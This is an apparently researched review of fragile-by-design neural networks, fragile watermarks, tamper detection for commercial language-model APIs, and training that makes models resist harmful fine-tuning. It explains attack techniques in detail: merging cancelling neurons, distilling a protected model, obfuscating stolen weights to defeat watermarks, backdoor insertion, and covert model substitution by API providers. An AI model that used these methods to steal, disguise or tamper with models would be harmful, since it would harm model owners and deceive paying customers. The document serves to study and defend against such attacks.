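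$$p_1\,\mathrm{relu}(\lambda_1 z) + \dots + p_m\,\mathrm{relu}(\lambda_m z) = (\lambda_1 p_1 + \dots + \lambda_m p_m)\,\mathrm{relu}(z).$$

The outgoing weight of the merged neuron is the scaled sum of the old ones. In the lopsided split above, the sum is 0.25 × 3,000 − 0.75 × 996 = 3, which is the original weight. The fakes' scaled weights in each group add up to zero, so a group of only fakes disappears, and the fakes in a mixed group don't affect its sum. The merged network computes the same function without the large opposing terms that made it fragile.

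*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) uses this fact to describe what a layer computes. The description has one entry for each hyperplane, giving the total contribution of the neurons on it, which is zero if they cancel. The function is the same however many neurons produced the total and whichever of them were added later.

Merging is also fast. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) gives an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer that use the S-shaped function tanh in place of ReLU. It reduces any such network to the smallest one that computes exactly the same function. The slowest step is sorting the neurons, so the running time for h neurons is proportional to h log h, which grows only slightly faster than h and far slower than an exponential.

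The best support for MimosaNet's claim is a hard problem that Farrugia-Roberts found, which arises when neurons are only nearly duplicates. Deciding whether some network within a given small distance could be reduced to a given size is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. This concerns the worst cases, though, and Farrugia-Roberts also gives a quick method that finds an approximate answer. There may be another defence against merging, because Theiss and colleagues point out that two networks can compute the same function, contain nothing that the known rules can remove, and still not be convertible into each other by those rules. A fragile network of that sort would be much better protected than one that relies on a large number of combinations, but MimosaNet's splitting does not produce one.

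### When the pieces are not parallel

A designer might try to prevent merging by giving the pieces slightly different boundaries, and Szentannai and colleagues may have done this. In their tiny example, one original neuron has incoming weights of −1 and 7, so the second weight is 7 times the size of the first. In the neuron's two printed pieces, the second weight is about 7.05 and 7.01 times the size of the first, and rounding cannot explain the difference.

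The linear system then no longer guarantees the same function, because Ap = c adds up the neurons' weights as if every neuron were on. This is again an inference from the equations. For example, 3·relu(2x + 1) could be replaced by 3·relu(x) + 3·relu(x + 1). The new weights solve the system exactly, since the slopes add up to 6 and the constants to 3. The two versions agree for any positive x, but at x = −0.25 the original gives 1.5 and the replacement gives 2.25, because the new neuron relu(x) is off.

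Even exact pieces can change the network's function. The outgoing weights of each group must add up to the original neuron's weight, but Ap = c does not ensure this if the original layer had more than N + 1 neurons. The system then has solutions that shift outgoing weight from one group to another, and these preserve the function only where both groups are active. The width condition that Szentannai and colleagues recommend therefore allows some solutions that change the function. An owner could avoid this by fixing the sum for each group separately.

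The same restriction appears in work on shrinking networks. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) describes a way to remove neurons without changing the output for any permitted input. If one neuron's incoming weights are a combination of several others', the method merges it into them, but only after checking that all the neurons involved are on for every permitted input.

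Pieces with exactly the same boundary preserve the function everywhere, but a thief can merge them. The designer can make merging harder by giving the pieces different boundaries, but then the released network is no longer guaranteed to give the same answers as the original. With outgoing weights in the thousands, a small mismatch could change an output a good deal.

### Imitating the outputs instead

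The distillation test has a simpler problem. Szentannai and colleagues trained their students to imitate the hidden layers, where the cancelling neurons produce large, useless signals. A thief who wants a working digit classifier doesn't need those signals and can train a student on the final outputs alone. The fragile network is supposed to give the same output as the original for every input, so this student would be trained on the same targets with either network, and fragility couldn't make its task harder. Szentannai and colleagues did not report testing this.

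The thief would need inputs to try. Work from the same period shows that for MNIST these need not be the original training images. In *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* (2019), a student trained only on its teacher's responses to random noise reached 87.58% accuracy. With artificial images from another network, trained to produce useful examples, the student reached 97.91%. *Generative Adversarial Simulator* (2020) reports 98.79% for a student trained without the original images, close to the 98.92% for one trained with all 60,000 of them. The teacher scored 99.35%.

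Neither paper used a fragile teacher. If a method also drew on the teacher's inner activations, cancelling neurons might well disturb it. MNIST is also an easy case. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the 2020 method reached only 81.33%, against 91.17% for the teacher and 89.66% for a student trained on the full data. A thief without data would lose significant accuracy on harder tasks, but would lose just as much when copying an ordinary network.

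An attacker can get around any protection that relies on fragile weights alone by distilling the model, which means training a student network on its outputs. The student's weights give the owner no evidence of copying.

### The same devices in a thief's hands

Four years later, another group used neuron splitting and cancelling neurons for the opposite purpose. In *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023) showed how a thief could use them to hide a stolen network from its owner. They call splitting NeuronSplit and a group of cancelling neurons a NeuronClique. They do not cite MimosaNet and seem to have developed the same techniques independently.

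The targets were nine robust white-box watermarks, which an owner reads from a network's weights or inner activations rather than from its answers. Most of these schemes rely on particular numbers being in particular places. When the thief adds neurons, the layer changes size and the numbers move. For eight of the nine schemes, the owner's program for reading the watermark would not run.

Yan and colleagues then helped the owner by trimming each layer back to its expected size, dropping the neurons with the smallest weights. In most cases the watermark still failed the ownership test, often after the thief had added fewer than 5% more neurons. One network contained the text "this is my signature", but after the thief had increased the number of neurons by half, the owner recovered a string of meaningless symbols. The exception was Lottery, which stores its mark as a QR code. Yan and colleagues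 say it would hold up better than the other schemes if its designers dealt with the change of size.

All nine stolen networks kept their scores to the last digit after the neurons were added. They included a residual network for image recognition, which scored 67.94% before and after, an image generator, and a program that writes captions for pictures. This supports MimosaNet in one respect, since it shows that both devices preserve the function of networks much larger and more varied than an MNIST classifier. However, Yan and colleagues gave the added neurons weights of ordinary size and did not measure whether the networks became fragile.

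However, someone who stole a MimosaNet could add more neurons of ordinary size, and the network would still recognise digits, as it would after a shuffle. The owner could then no longer compute the average distance between corresponding weights, because the two networks' layers would have different widths. To identify the copy, the owner would first have to strip out the added neurons, but a tool that does that could also strip out the owner's cancelling neurons.

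### How well anyone can find added neurons

Because the owner in this scenario wants to undo the thief's work, Yan and colleagues also tested how easy it is to find added neurons. Their results are the most direct evidence on whether fake neurons can be hidden, as the MimosaNet paper claims.

They first considered an owner who knows that somebody has added neurons but not how. This owner uses two standard outlier-detection methods to look for neurons with unusual weights. Neurons with all-zero weights were the easiest to find, and NeuronSplit's were the hardest because their weights follow the same distribution as the normal ones. In their conference slides, Yan and colleagues report that this approach is about 50% accurate and count it as a failure.

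The outlier methods would probably find MimosaNet's neurons more easily than those of Yan and colleagues, who could choose weights of ordinary size because their neurons only had to be present. A cancelling neuron that makes a network fragile has to make a very large contribution to the next layer, and rescaling its weights can't reduce that contribution. If it contributes a million times as much as an ordinary neuron, its incoming and outgoing weights will both be around a thousand times larger than usual, even when the network's owner balances them as well as possible. So making a network more fragile also makes these neurons harder to hide, at least within a single layer. This is again an inference, since nobody has tested the outlier methods on a MimosaNet.

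An owner who knows how the method works does much better. Added neurons of the same group have incoming weights in the same proportions, so the owner can find them by comparing neurons with each other instead of looking for odd ones. The thief can obscure these proportions by adding neurons to several layers, since a neuron then also receives input from the added neurons in the layer before. The owner can overcome this by working forward from the first layer. This approach left no added neurons in any of the test networks.

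Yan and colleagues nevertheless considered the result a partial success for the thief, because removing the neurons did not restore the watermarks. The error rates, scaled so that anything above 50% means a lost watermark, were still between 52% and 62%. The thief had also rescaled the added neurons, and an owner without the original network could not know by how much, so the merged weights did not return to their original scale. Yan and colleagues expected that an owner with the original could restore the order and the scale, but they did not test this.

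This difficulty disappears with MimosaNet because the roles are reversed, with the owner adding the neurons and the thief wanting to remove them. The thief needs only a working network that tolerates changes, so there is no need to restore a watermark or recover the original scale. It is enough to remove the added neurons without harming the network's function, which was possible in these tests.

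*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this against a stronger version of the attack. Their program, CANON, runs a set of test inputs through the network and looks for neurons whose activations always rise and fall in proportion. It does not need the original network or knowledge of what the thief did. They tested it on four types of convolutional network with nine watermarks each, all trained on MNIST. The attack added 20% more neurons to every eligible layer and mixed several kinds of added neuron together. CANON removed the added neurons in every case without changing accuracy, usually in around ten seconds.

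Jiang and colleagues also report that they could read every watermark again after matching the networks to the original. Without that reference, most of the watermarks still scored around 0.5, about what random bits would give, as Yan and colleagues also found. This would not matter to someone stealing a MimosaNet either.

Ordinary training seems to produce very few neurons that look like duplicates. When Jiang and colleagues ran CANON on untampered residual networks, it removed nothing. Serra and colleagues tested their method on 93 MNIST networks trained in the usual way, and it could not remove a single neuron without changing the output. Neurons that share a boundary are therefore a fairly reliable sign that somebody added them, and a thief can probably delete them without losing neurons the network needs.

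These tests don't include the version of MimosaNet that would be hardest to undo, in which the pieces are only nearly parallel and have very large outgoing weights. A program that merged nearly proportional neurons as duplicates would introduce small errors, which the outgoing weights would magnify. In the tiny printed example, an error of 0.001 in one neuron's activation moves an output by about 4. The tests also don't cover language models, because CANON does not carry its changes across attention layers.

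## 2019 to 2026: fragile watermarks, which detect edits and leave the model working

Around the time that Szentannai and colleagues were making networks that break when edited, other researchers were developing fragile watermarks, which only detect edits. A company that uploads a network to a cloud service can't see what happens to it there. An intruder might plant a backdoor, which makes the network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger pattern appears, or the provider might compress the network to save money. Users would probably not notice either change, because the network would still work well enough.

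The term "fragile watermark" also describes marks in text. For example, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, put a fragile signal into a language model's output to show whether anyone has altered a passage. Such marks don't show whether anyone has edited the model's weights.

### When a file hash is enough

Anyone who holds the weights can check them with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. The owner publishes the string, and the user recomputes it and compares the two. Changing one bit of one weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash under SHA-256, a common hash function. The check takes little compute and doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. A hospital that runs a diagnostic network on its own computers probably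 needs only this check.

*A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) lists some limits of hashing. The person checking the model may be unable to compute the hash, and a harmless change, such as an edited comment in the file, produces a false alarm. Some users also want to locate or repair the damage.

The first limit matters most in the cloud. As He, Zhang and Lee (2018) point out in *VerIDeep*, a dishonest provider can show the customer the right hash, or even the original file, while answering queries with a different model. The customer can then check the model only through its answers.

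### Inputs that reveal small edits

Zecheng He and colleagues introduced sensitive samples at a computer vision conference in 2019. Their method leaves the network unchanged and searches for inputs whose outputs change a lot when the weights change a little. Ordinary test images are poor at detecting edits because an attacker tries to preserve the network's answers to them. In one experiment, an attacker retrained a traffic-sign network to misread stop signs, and two ordinary images revealed the change only 10.6% of the time.

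Let W be the weights, Δw an unknown edit and $f_i$ the network's i-th output. For a small edit, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$f_i(W+\Delta w, x) \approx f_i(W,x) + \left(\frac{\partial f_i(W,x)}{\partial W}\right)^{\!\top} \Delta w.$$

The customer doesn't know Δw in advance but can choose x to make the gradient large. The method therefore maximises

$$S(x) = \sum_i \left\|\frac{\partial f_i(W,x)}{\partial W}\right\|^2,$$

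while keeping x a valid image and close to a real one, so that the provider can't recognise it as a test. The search starts from a real image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises S.

An edit at right angles to the gradient has almost no effect on the output, even if the gradient is large. For independent random changes with variance σ², the expected squared change in the outputs is approximately σ²S(x). S(x) is therefore a good measure of sensitivity to random noise but only a rough guide to whether a planned attack will show.

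A single sample can also miss an edit because it leaves some neurons off. At x = −1, the example neuron 3·relu(2x + 1) outputs zero, and would still do so if its outgoing weight changed from 3 to 300. He and colleagues therefore generate 100 candidate samples and pick the one that switches on the most neurons, then repeatedly add the candidate that switches on the most neurons not yet covered. In a face-recognition network, ten samples chosen this way covered 3,296 of 4,096 neurons.

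The table shows how often at least one sample's label changed after an edit, when the service returned only its top label.

| Edit | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face-recognition network | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Retraining to misread stop signs | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Compression from 32 to 8 bits per weight | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% | 99.1% |

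If the service returned its top three labels, a single sample detected each of the three edits every time. There were no false alarms, because an unedited classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. However, the method can't distinguish an attack from the customer's own update, so every update requires a new set of samples.

### Samples on the boundary

S measures how much the output changes, but many services return only a label, which changes only if the output crosses a decision boundary. Suppose the example network answers "yes" when 3·relu(2x + 1) is above 9, so the boundary is at x = 1. Somebody lowers the outgoing weight from 3 to 2.99.

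The output at x = 2 falls from 15 to 14.95, and the answer is still "yes". It would not change until the weight had dropped to 1.8. At x = 1.001 the output falls from 9.006 to 8.976, which flips the answer to "no". S is 70 at x = 2 and only about 27 at x = 1.001, so it is higher for the input whose answer does not reveal the edit.

Later designs therefore look for inputs near the boundary. Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation*, train a second network to generate images for which the classifier gives several classes almost equal probability. They need only the classifier's answers, not its weights. Their training penalises differences between the class probabilities, and this penalty is essential for detecting edits. Fine-tuning the classifier's last layer changed none of the 100 test labels when the penalty was very small,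 but changed about three quarters of them on average when it was largest.

The generated images can look odd enough that a provider could filter them out. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by starting with ordinary training images and changing them too slightly for a person to notice. The resulting samples detected weight changes of around 0.0001.

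A single boundary sample detects movement of the boundary in only one direction. If somebody raises the example's outgoing weight to 3.01, the answer at x = 1.001 remains "yes". But at x = 0.999 the output rises from 8.994 to 9.024, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes". Using both inputs catches either edit.

Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, build pairs of inputs that lie just on either side of the network's decision boundary. They find an input near the boundary where the network's final activations are large, change it in tiny steps until the label changes, and keep the versions from just before and just after. When there are many classes, it is hard to find an input to which the network assigns equal probability for all of them, so they add a small layer, generated from a secret key, that reduces the classes to two.

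For a network that recognises 102 kinds of flower, one pair detected a backdoor 99.2% of the time, while pairs of samples from two earlier methods detected it about 48% of the time. After fine-tuning with a learning rate of one billionth, which changed none of the network's predicted labels for ordinary test images, a pair detected the edit 74% of the time. Pairing helped much less in detecting that the weights had been rounded to 8 bits. *SDBF*, a more recent method for services that return only a label, looks for places where the decision boundary is steep.

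### Marks that change the weights

Some fragile watermarks require the owner to alter the network first. In *Reversible Watermarking in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Integrity Authentication*, Guan, Feng and colleagues (2021) hide a SHA-256 hash in the weights. They choose weights that matter little to the output, take two digits from each and treat the resulting whole numbers like brightness values in an image.

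Suppose 50 is the most common value and 57 never occurs. The method raises every value from 51 to 56 by one, which leaves 51 unused. Each 50 can then store one bit, by staying at 50 for a 0 or becoming 51 for a 1. A user with the right settings reads the bits, reverses the shifts to recover the original weights exactly, and checks that their hash matches the hidden one. While the mark is in place, it changes the network's accuracy by less than 0.5%.

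*DeepiSign* (2021) hides a separate secret and its hash in every layer. According to the survey by Gao and colleagues, Neunac marks blocks of weights and can show which block someone changed, though it does not detect every edit. These methods require access to the weights, so an ordinary file hash is an alternative. Unlike a file hash, the mark is stored in the network and copied with it, and it may also help locate the damage.

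*DeepAuth*, by Lao, Zhao and colleagues, alters a network's weights, but the signature can be checked by querying the network. The method is meant to give each customer a slightly different version of the network with its own signature, which consists of that version's answers to ten secret inputs. These inputs, called key samples, lie close to the decision boundary and far from natural images.

To write a signature, they record three consecutive inputs on a path across the boundary, with the key sample in the middle. The boundary initially lies between the first input and the key sample. They retrain the network to change only the key sample's label, which moves the boundary to between the key sample and the third input. The key sample remains close to the boundary, so the signature is still easy to break.

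They made 1,024 versions of a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. About 2% of the network's answers to ordinary images changed, but accuracy changed by less than 0.1% because the new mistakes and corrections nearly cancelled out. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy fell by 0.92% to 1.57%.

Five rounds of fine-tuning were enough to erase the ImageNet signature. Backdoors broke every CIFAR-10 signature in 1,000 attempts, while on MNIST 2% survived.

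### Harmless edits and false alarms

An owner may not want an alarm after every edit. Providers often prune a network to make it faster, and a customer might accept this. *High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks* (2021) criticises sensitive samples on these grounds. With eight samples, only 0.04% of pruned networks passed the test, even though pruning may reduce accuracy by well under one percentage point.

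He and colleagues would count most of those alarms as successes, because they treat secret compression as a breach of contract. Whether an alarm is false depends on what the customer agreed to.

Semi-fragile watermarks let the owner permit some edits. In their survey, Gao and colleagues trace the idea to a 2024 method that accepts lightly pruned networks and flags backdoored ones. The designer has to find test inputs whose answers change after forbidden edits but not after permitted ones. Moving the inputs further from the boundary would not be enough, because that only makes the test ignore smaller edits, and a backdoor can be a smaller edit than pruning. In the example, the answer for an input at x = 1.05 changes only after the outgoing weight has fallen by more than 3%. Gao and colleagues note that the right settings are hard to choose and vary with the situation.

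### Language models

Language models are harder to check for edits because they usually pick each token at random from several likely ones. An unedited model can therefore give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer is only weak evidence of an edit.

In *ESF*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025) record which tokens the original model could plausibly produce at certain positions. If a model produces any other token there, they conclude that somebody has tampered with it. Computing S for a model with billions of weights would be slow, so they look for prompts that produce large activations just before the last layer. By Evans and Tanner's formula, even a small change to that layer's weights can then alter the output. With five prompts, the method detected at least 99.2% of edits, including fine-tuning, compression and backdoors.

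An honest provider might also change the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, try to avoid false alarms from this. If H(x) is the entropy of the next token, a measure of how undecided the model is, they look for prompts that maximise

$$J(x) = \|\nabla_\theta H(x)\| - \lambda H(x).$$

The first term rewards sensitivity to the weights θ, and the second favours prompts that the original model answers predictably. Changing the temperature raises all the token probabilities to the same power and then rescales them to sum to one, so the test checks whether any single power could explain the observed answers. In a difficult case, where the attacker had fine-tuned a model only slightly, the test reached up to 98.8% accuracy with five prompts.

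The paper incorrectly guarantees that the chance of an unedited model giving something other than its most likely token is at most the entropy H divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. The entropy is about 0.33, so the formula puts the chance at no more than 3%, but the true chance is 10%. A weaker limit of H holds, so predictable prompts still reduce false alarms.

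Both methods need the original weights to find their prompts. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the ability to send queries. They look for prompts where two tokens are tied for first place, and set the temperature as low as possible. If the model's scores for the two tokens differ by d and the temperature is τ, the probability of the higher-scoring one, ignoring all other tokens, is

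$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/\tau}}.$$

Suppose an edit changes d from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, a change that would take very many queries to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the model goes from giving each of two answers half the time to nearly always giving the same one. Chauvin and colleagues proved that as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small edit becomes easy to detect if the two answers were exactly tied, and nearly impossible to detect otherwise.

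Exact ties should almost never happen, but limited numerical precision makes them fairly common. To find them, the researchers sent very short prompts three times each and kept the ones that got different answers. They found at least one such prompt on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial services, depending on how hard they searched.

In laboratory tests, the new method scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with hourly monitoring that cost about $2.20 a year. The best other method that also used only text answers scored 0.61 at that price. The new method scored 0.87 at detecting even a single step of fine-tuning.

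The team then monitored 53 services for 23 days. It sent three queries per prompt each day, using five prompts for nearly all the services. Eight services had lasting changes. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests from one Mistral model to another.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same team, describes a related method that detected one step of fine-tuning from a single token of output, at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. The method needs the service to reveal token probabilities, and many services don't.

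By late 2026 an outsider can often detect a very small edit to a commercial language model for a few dollars a year. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the basic problem that a customer who pays for a model with 70 billion weights may be getting one with 8 billion. A provider who cheats only some of the time is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers one who sends only a fraction of requests to the cheaper model.

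Honest providers also use different system prompts and sampling settings, which a fair test must allow for. Rival tests adjusted to allow for them had no power to detect a provider who used a substitute model for 10% of 200 answers. *API-TAIL* relies on honest settings shifting all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that look unusual for the advertised model at any temperature. This method can expose a replacement model, but it is not designed to detect a small edit to the advertised one.

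### Detecting an edit or disabling the model

Fragile watermarks and fragile-by-design models both rely on outputs that are sensitive to the weights, and S expresses this connection exactly. For the example neuron at x = 1, S equals the largest curvature calculated earlier. Adding the cancelling pair raises S for every input that switches the pair on.

| Input x | S, original neuron | S, with the cancelling pair |
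|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.0 million |
| 1 | 27 | 8.0 million |
| 2 | 70 | 18.0 million |

He et al. keep the weights fixed and search for inputs whose outputs are unusually sensitive to weight edits. Checking those outputs can detect an edit, but the edited model still works. The MimosaNet method changes the weights so that, in effect, every input is this sensitive, which makes an edited model fail.

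| | Fragile watermark | Fragile-by-design model |
|---|---|---|
| What an edit breaks | A hidden mark, or the answers to a few test inputs | The answers to most inputs |
| Who notices | Whoever runs the check | Anyone who uses the model |
| Whether the owner must alter the weights first | No for sensitive samples, yes for hidden hashes and DeepAuth | Yes |
| What a harmless edit costs | An unnecessary investigation, or a new set of samples | The use of the edited model |
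| What happens to a thief who edits a copy | The copy still works | The copy fails, unless the thief removes the protection first |

In *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks*, Robinette, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) compare a fragile watermark to an alarm, which alerts people to a change without preventing it. They train image-generating networks to produce a chosen pattern when given a trigger image. Their formal definition of success requires that, after an edit, the pattern disappears and the network still handles ordinary images properly. A fragile-by-design model would be built to fail the second requirement.

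Who notices an edit matters most when the person running the model made it. A cloud provider who compressed a customer's fragile model would ruin it and find out immediately, so the customer would not need to send test queries. But the provider could then restore the original or replace it with an ordinary model of similar quality, and the customer would still need sensitive samples to detect the replacement.

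When a network is tested from outside, neither approach detects changes that leave its outputs the same, such as shuffling its neurons or merging MimosaNet's cancelling neurons. A file hash would reveal both changes, but a cloud customer may not care about them, since the service still gives the right answers.

Fragile watermarks are also weak evidence of theft. An unedited copy would pass the test, and a DeepAuth signature could show which customer leaked it, but the thief can erase the signature with a little fine-tuning. The copy then fails the test, just as an independently trained network would. Putting the signature in a fragile-by-design model might prevent this, because fine-tuning would also ruin the copy, but the model would have to stay broken when the thief kept training it.

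## 2022 to 2026: training models so that fine-tuning fails

MimosaNet modifies a trained network, mainly so that random noise in its weights makes it fail. From 2022, researchers worked on fine-tuning, which is harder to defeat, and tried to train models to fail when fine-tuned.

Most of these methods were meant to prevent misuse more than theft. A developer who publishes a model's weights wants people to use them, but then can't stop a government, for example, from fine-tuning the model to identify dissidents. The methods are also designed to do less than MimosaNet. They keep the model's outputs only roughly the same, and most block fine-tuning only for tasks the developer has chosen in advance.

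### Self-destructing models

The idea comes from Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted a released model to stay useful for its intended task, but to be so hard to adapt to a harmful one that an adversary "would rather start from scratch". Their yardstick is therefore a network with random weights. Let M be the score on the harmful task, f a way of fine-tuning, $D_n$ a set of n training examples, θ the released weights and $\theta^r$ random ones. The released model's advantage is

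$$\mathcal{E}_n = \max_f M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_f M\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big).$$

The defence succeeds if this is zero or less. Both terms use the best settings the adversary can find, so a model shouldn't pass just because somebody fine-tuned it at a bad learning rate.

Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), simulates the attack during training. An inner loop takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it on the harmful task for K steps. An outer loop then changes the original weights so that the copy would have done worse, while keeping the model good at the desired task. If $\ell^d$ is the loss on the desired task and $\ell^h_k$ is the copy's harmful-task loss after k steps, the update is

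$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\ell^d - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^h_k\Big).$$

The simulated attacker improves too, because the procedure also tunes its learning rate and the starting weights of its last layer.

On a task with two possible answers, a model can get a very high loss by always giving the wrong one. An adversary could then recover the right answers by swapping the labels. To prevent this, Henderson and colleagues adjust the copy's outputs in the attacker's favour before measuring the loss.

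The researchers tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. The aim was a model that could identify each person's profession but resisted fine-tuning to identify gender. They replaced the pronouns with "they" because even a random network could otherwise learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. An adversary who tried 50 combinations of settings did only about as well as when starting from a random network. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning during training was enough to resist up to 1,000 real steps, and without this simulation, called the inner loop, the defence had no apparent effect.

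The developer has to know the harmful task and collect data for it, and collecting that data is risky. The experiment also covered only one pair of tasks and a tiny model.

### SOPHON

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to image models with up to 54 million weights. Earlier work on "non-transferable learning" had made models bad at restricted tasks, but most of it did not address fine-tuning, according to the survey *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025). When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, it reached 84% accuracy on the restricted task, about the same as an unprotected model.

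SOPHON looks for weights that minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\big[L_A(\varphi(\theta))\big] + \mu\,L_S(\theta).$$

Here φ is a randomly chosen way of fine-tuning, $L_A$ is the loss on the restricted task, $L_S$ is the loss on the original task, and μ sets the balance between them. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on the restricted task for 50 steps, with a random learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² and a random batch size. Some copies start with a new, random last layer.
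2. After every step, test the copy on other examples of the restricted task.
3. Add up the results and change the original weights so that the copy would have done worse.
4. Train the model on its original task to repair the damage.

Deng and colleagues ran 800 rounds. To keep the cost down, they simplified the third step. If the copy takes a single step of size α and ends at weights θ′, the gradient of its final loss with respect to the starting weights is

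$$\nabla_\theta L_A\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_A(\theta)\big) = (I - \alpha H)\,\nabla L_A(\theta'),$$

where H is the Hessian. They dropped αH and used only $\nabla L_A(\theta')$. The simplified method therefore doesn't directly look for the high curvature that makes large steps dangerous.

The third step also needs an unusual loss. A classifier's standard loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct class. As p approaches zero, this loss grows without limit, and the size of its gradient with respect to the correct class's score, 1 − p, increases. A method that maximises this loss therefore never converges. In several of Deng and colleagues' trials, training diverged or produced invalid numbers.

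SOPHON minimises −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The gradient of this loss has size p, so it fades as the model gets worse. Another version needs no labels and trains the model to give every class the same probability. This version blocks any classification of the restricted images, whereas the version with labels could block racial profiling from faces and leave other face-recognition tasks alone. Image generators of the kind tested learn to predict the noise in a picture, so SOPHON trains them to predict no noise in restricted images.

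### How well SOPHON held

The main test used a classifier trained on photographs from ten easy categories, with CIFAR-10 as the restricted task. The developer and the attacker each had half of the CIFAR-10 training images. Protection reduced accuracy on the original task from 99.6% to 96.2%, so the model made over nine times as many mistakes. After fine-tuning for 20 epochs (passes through the attacker's data), the protected model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 10.4% and 15.2%, depending on which layers the attacker reset or trained. Guessing gives 10%. A network trained from scratch reached 62.7%, and the unprotected model reached about 85%.

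Deng and colleagues also protected an image generator against learning to produce faces. This raised its error on its original images slightly, from 0.478 to 0.500. After 20 epochs of training on faces, the protected generator still had an error of 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch. The unprotected generator reached 0.457 in a single epoch.

The classifier did much worse against some other optimizers. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

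| Attacker's optimizer | From scratch, 20 epochs | Unprotected model, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2% | 85.0% | 10.6% | not reported |
| Adagrad | 64.2% | 84.6% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 89.9% | 50.2% | 75.6% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 87.3% | 56.4% | 78.8% |

Adagrad, Adam and Adadelta all adapt the step size to each weight. With Adam or Adadelta, a patient attacker gets a better model than by training from scratch, though Deng and colleagues estimate that this takes about ten times the effort. Their definition counts this as a partial success for the attacker. The simulated attacker also used Adam, but it stopped after 50 steps, whereas 50 epochs is roughly 12,500 steps.

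Another result suggests that the model hadn't entirely lost the restricted ability. With momentum and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, its accuracy after fine-tuning was around 1%. On ten equally common classes, a model whose answers were unrelated to the images would average 10%. To score 1%, it must have been detecting the right class and avoiding it, which Henderson and colleagues' adjustment was meant to prevent. An attacker might be able to exploit this, for example by choosing the class the model ranks as least likely, but Deng and colleagues do not report trying it.

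SOPHON also does little to stop the kind of theft that MimosaNet was meant to prevent. Its training doesn't make performance on the original task fragile, so a thief could probably still disguise a copy by adding noise or by training it further on that task.

### Collapse in a chosen direction

In 2025 two groups designed language models that would collapse if someone fine-tuned them on harmful data. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, argue that earlier defences only make harmful fine-tuning slower. The gradient still points towards lower loss, so an attacker can use a larger learning rate or more data. Their method, SEAM, trains the model so that the gradient on harmful data, $g_a$, and the gradient on harmless data, $g_b$, point in opposite directions. A small step of harmful fine-tuning changes the loss on harmless data by about

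$$-\eta\, g_a^\top g_b,$$

which is positive when the gradients are opposed. So the attacker damages the model's general abilities with each such step.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, simulate one step of harmful fine-tuning and train the model to be useless after it:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla\ell_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big).$$

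The first loss keeps the released model safe and helpful. The collapse loss is low if, after the simulated step, the model repeats a fixed word such as "error" whatever the input. The result is close to a fragile-by-design model, but it is meant to collapse only when edited in one direction, and harmless fine-tuning should still work. Yi and colleagues were considering companies that fine-tune models for their customers, so their attacker supplies the data but doesn't run the training.

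### Private mask pre-training

All these methods need examples of what they are supposed to block. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to hinder fine-tuning for any task and let the developer decide who could still fine-tune the model. Their method, private mask pre-training (PMP), has to start when the model is first trained.

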